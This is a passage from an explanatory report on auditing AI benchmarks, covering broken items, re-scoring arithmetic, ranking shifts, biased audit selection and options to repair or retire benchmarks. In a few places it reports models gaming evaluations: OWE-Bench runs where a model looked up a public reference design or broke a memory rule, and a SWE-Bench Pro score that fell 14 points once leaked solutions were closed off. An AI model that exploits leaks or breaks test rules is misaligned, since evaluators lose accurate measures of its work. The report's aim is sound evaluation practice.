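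- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's responses. It marked the other 56% wrong.
- While fixing one bug, they introduced another. The new scoring program searched for the answer only among the model's 50 likeliest next words, usually didn't find it, and fell back on the more common answer.
- One way of calculating error margins ignored that the original and edited questions came in pairs, which made the margins unreliable.

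Even with correct software, a ratio near zero on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, could mean that the model is fair or that the test isn't working. One of the edits replaces one demographic group with another. A fair model shouldn't change its answer, and one of the two models never did. But that model scored only 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

Li and colleagues developed six checks for audits of this kind. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks existed only as proposals. The result is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks. The study does show that these faults can produce believable numbers, but it used two models and 200 questions per benchmark, which is too little to show how common the faults are in other audits.

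They ask auditors to publish a log of every bug they find, with the wrong number it produced, how they found it, how they fixed it, and how much the fix changed the result. An audit without such a log may have had no bugs, or the auditors may not have looked for any.

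## Correcting, re-scoring or retiring a flawed benchmark

After an audit finds broken items in a benchmark, people want to know what the scores would be without them. This depends on how often models pass the broken items. Let *b* be the share of items that are broken. Then

observed score = (1 − *b*) × pass rate on valid items + *b* × pass rate on broken items

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, and the best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks. Passing every valid task would give it only 70%, so the other 10.3 points must come from broken tasks. The model therefore passed at least 10.3 / 30, or about a third, of the broken tasks. If it passed only 85% of the valid tasks, it must have passed about 69% of the broken ones.

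Removing the broken tasks could therefore move this score in either direction. The pass rate on valid tasks could be as high as 100%, or as low as 72% if the model passed every broken task.

### How a model can pass a broken task

Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorised fixes can all let a model pass a broken task. Weak tests alone probably don't explain the SWE-Bench Pro result, because they were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in one OpenAI review and 9.4% in the other. Even if the best model passed all of these and every valid task, it would still have had to pass 15% to 20% of the other broken tasks to reach its score. Some of those may also have had weak tests, since the engineers often gave a task several labels.

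Auditors can partly separate these explanations. *TestJack* (2026) describes a way to look for weak tests by taking a model's patch that passed and searching for a new test of one of the task's requirements that the patch fails but the developer's fix passes. For over-strict tests, an auditor could change the function name they require to another natural one. A model that guesses would sometimes choose the new name, while a model that remembers the fix would keep using the old one.

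### What corrections did to scores

Wang and colleagues, who built Auto Benchmark Audit, recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks their AI auditor had flagged. They report average gains of 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which appear to be percentage points. The leader's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 11.6 points, or about 15% in relative terms.

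About half of the score gain on SWE-bench Verified comes from removing tasks with only minor issues. By the auditor's definition, an expert could resolve a minor issue with some research, so many of these tasks may be difficult but fair. The minor flags are also less reliable. Wang and colleagues fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, but with only 19 of 30 minor findings from a wider set of benchmarks. Removing only the tasks with major issues raised scores by about five points, which is probably a better estimate of how much the broken tasks had lowered them.

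Other corrections lower scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long engineering tasks, reviewed all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard and set eight scores to zero. In six of the eight runs, the model had looked up a public reference design, and in the other two it had broken a rule about memory use. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranks changed. The effect was much larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points when Jain reran the benchmark with leaked solutions closed off.

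### When rankings change

Suppose model A leads model B on the full benchmark. Removing the broken items reverses their order if

*b* × (A's pass rate on broken items − B's pass rate on broken items) > A's lead

For example, suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are broken. Model A passes 50 of the broken tasks and 350 of the valid ones, for a score of 80%. Model B passes 40 and 355, for 79%. A's ten-point advantage on the broken tasks adds two points to its overall margin, because those tasks are 20% of the benchmark. That is more than its one-point lead, so B scores higher on the valid tasks alone, 88.8% to 87.5%.

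Removing 5% of a benchmark's items can't reverse a lead of more than five percentage points. Removing items that every model fails doesn't change how the models rank.

Removing flawed questions may change a benchmark's ranking of models very little, as the medical audit in *From Small to Large* shows. In November 2026, the paper reported that an AI auditor and a second reviewer had both rejected the answer keys to 125 questions. Removing these questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points. All twelve had missed the same 65 of them, which explains much of the rise and why it was so similar across models.

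The removal changed the order in one place. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, and afterward V4 Flash led by 89.87% to 89.56%. These scores imply that V4 Pro lost 28 correct answers and V4 Flash lost 19. A difference of nine questions is too small to show which model is better.

Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after a correction. They estimate that about 5% of the questions were invalid, so R1 can't have been much more than five points behind any model it overtook. When many models score within a few points of each other, a small share of invalid questions can determine most of the ranking.

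Rankings can also depend on which flawed tasks are removed. The coding agent Warp was 11th on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It fell to 15th when Wang and colleagues removed only tasks with major issues, but rose to fourth when they also removed tasks with minor issues. The top three entries stayed the same both times. After the broader removal, less than one point separated fourth place from 15th.

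### Removing only the items that strong models fail

Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has no faults, and a strong model passes 400 of them (80%). Auditors review only the 100 failures, because faults seem most likely there, and wrongly remove a fifth of them (20 tasks). The score rises to 400 / 480, or 83.3%. If they had reviewed all 500 tasks with the same error rate, they would have removed 20 failures and 80 passes, and the score would have stayed at 320 / 400, or 80%.

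The bias favours the model whose failures the auditors read. If a second model also passed 400 tasks and failed 12 of the 20 removed tasks, its new score is 392 / 480, or 81.7%. The first model then leads by almost two points, although neither is better.

More careful reviewers would remove fewer sound tasks, but they would still miss tasks that let bad work pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently. This was a sensible way to find unfair tasks, and OpenAI used the result to justify dropping the benchmark. If it had instead deleted the 82 faulty tasks and re-scored the models, the published scores would have been biased upwards, especially for o3.

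The medical audit avoided part of this problem. Its auditor couldn't see the models' answers, and the audit flagged none of the 60 questions it included that all twelve models had answered correctly. But the other 552 questions it checked were chosen because the four leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models had failed them. Nobody audited the remaining 2,464 questions, which could still have wrong answer keys that the leading models happen to match.

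*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) sets out a stricter design for studying leakage. The auditors record the exact revision of the evidence they use. They choose comparison tasks from the same software projects without looking at models' results, and screen both groups for leaked answers in the same way. A similar approach would work for removing broken items:

1. Save the benchmark version and the models' outputs.
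2. Write down what counts as broken, and which faults lead to repair, removal or no change.
3. Review every item or a random sample. If there is time only for suspicious items, include suspicious passes as well as suspicious failures.
4. Keep scores and verdicts from the reviewers until they have made their decisions.
5. Re-score all the models on the same corrected set, and show how the results change under a stricter and a looser rule.

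### Repair, replace or retire

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair items and number the versions | Most items are sound and experts agree on the fixes | Old scores aren't comparable with new ones |
| Publish full and cleaned scores side by side | Someone has labelled the broken items but not repaired them | People may quote whichever score suits them |
| Refresh the items regularly | Leakage is the main problem | Each batch needs an audit and may differ in difficulty |
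| Keep a private test set | Public items keep reaching training data | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Commission new tasks from experts | The faults come from how the items were collected | Expert time, and usually a smaller test |
| Retire the benchmark | It no longer separates the models of interest, or its answers have leaked widely | A break in the record, and a replacement that may be no better |

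Truong and colleagues note that most benchmarks rarely change after release because manual review costs so much. Repairs are easier before anyone has published scores. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, found at least one defect in 87 of its 138 tasks and repaired every fixable one before release. It also planted 4,008 small bugs in the code to check the hidden tests, which detected 2,999 of them, or about 75%. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless, but a repaired task can still have weak tests.

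Repairing a benchmark after release can leave two different versions with the same name. The Center for AI Safety ran SWE-Bench Pro with its own patches against leaked solutions and warned that the official copies might remain unpatched. A version number should therefore cover the test environment as well as the tasks and graders. Evaluators can regrade saved responses if a repair changes only an answer key or a test, but they have to rerun every model on the task if it changes the instructions.

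Publishing two scores, one for the full benchmark and one for a cleaned subset, takes less work, and Wang and colleagues recommend it. Readers can then see how much a result depends on disputed items, provided that everyone uses the same subset.

*From Small to Large* recommends refreshing medical benchmarks instead of retiring them. Developers would release new questions on a fixed schedule, and models would get separate scores on questions newer than their training cutoff. Before releasing a question, developers would check whether models can reconstruct it from its answer options alone. If several models can, the question would be rewritten and clinicians would validate the new version.

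Refreshing a benchmark won't help much if the faults come from the source of its items, as with tests taken from old pull requests. This is why OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks instead. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is a partial step in that direction. Experts design recipes that an AI agent uses to write tests adapted to each submitted solution. This should reduce false fails, but it also makes grading depend on a model's judgement. The bug-fixing tasks still come from existing pull requests, so models may have seen the fixes.

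Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps the format of ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, but has new tasks. In both benchmarks, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto built 50 such tasks, with extra checks for duplicate tests, exploits and unfairness. The new name makes it harder to confuse the two sets of scores. However, a score based on 50 tasks can have an error margin of up to 14 points either way.

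Whether to retire a benchmark depends on which models people want to compare. On MedQA, the six larger models in the medical study scored within six points of one another, while the smaller ones scored from 67.5% to 94.0%. A hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers could still learn a lot from MedQA.

A replacement benchmark needs an audit too, as OpenAI's short-lived recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro showed. Wang and colleagues' tool costs an average of $0.60 per task, so a first check of all 731 public tasks would cost about $440.

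### Secrecy and outside checking

Scale AI published 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and keeps another 858 private. It doesn't publish models' results on the private tasks. These are less likely to leak through copies of the benchmark, although they come from public code projects. But OpenAI and Datacurve could find faults in the public tasks only because they could read them. The private tasks come from similar sources and may well have similar faults, which outsiders can't check for.

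AI companies also report scores on internal benchmarks. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how it had been checked, and gave no results for other companies' models.

Keeping some test items private is useful because a public test may be in the next model's training data within months. But if the answer key is wrong, a private test can mislead its owner for years. A reasonable compromise is to let independent auditors read the private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates they find. The owner can also release old items as new ones replace them, so outsiders can eventually check the earlier scores.

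### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe the review process, what was removed, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken to limit leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also report a score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same standard for internal benchmarks.

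He criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two SWE-bench audits without the label for each task. With the labels and a model's results on each task, anyone could replace the range of 72% to 100% calculated at the start of this section with an exact pass rate on the valid tasks. They could also check the tasks on which OpenAI's two reviews disagreed. OpenAI has advised people to stop relying on the benchmark, so the risk that labels might help a developer exploit weak tests is a poor reason to withhold them. Wang and colleagues released all their task annotations, and the medical audit released its flagged questions with the reasons for each flag.

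AI companies disclose some benchmark flaws. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI mentions evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-Bench Pro score in the GPT-5.5 announcement, and that Anthropic reports in its Opus 4.7 announcement that its memorisation checks flagged some SWE-bench problems. He objects that the companies still use these scores as headline results.

Basic information about how an evaluation was run is often missing too. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. Only one person did the scoring, so the exact averages are uncertain. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*,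 makes a similar complaint about company announcements. In September 2026, published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6, but the companies described their test setups in too little detail for a fair comparison.

A published score should come with:

- the exact version of the tasks, grader and test environment, including any local patches
- the exact model, its settings, prompts and tools, whether it had internet access, the number of attempts, and the cost
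- the full score and any cleaned score, each with an error margin
- the items that someone removed or changed, the reason for each, and whether the rule came before the results
- the measured rates of false passes and false fails, with the number of attempts that reviewers read
- the leakage checks, and how large a leak they could have detected
- the result and audit label for each item
- who carried out the audit, and whether they have a stake in the result.

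The owner of a private benchmark can't publish the item-level information without revealing part of the test, so an independent auditor should check that information and publish a summary.
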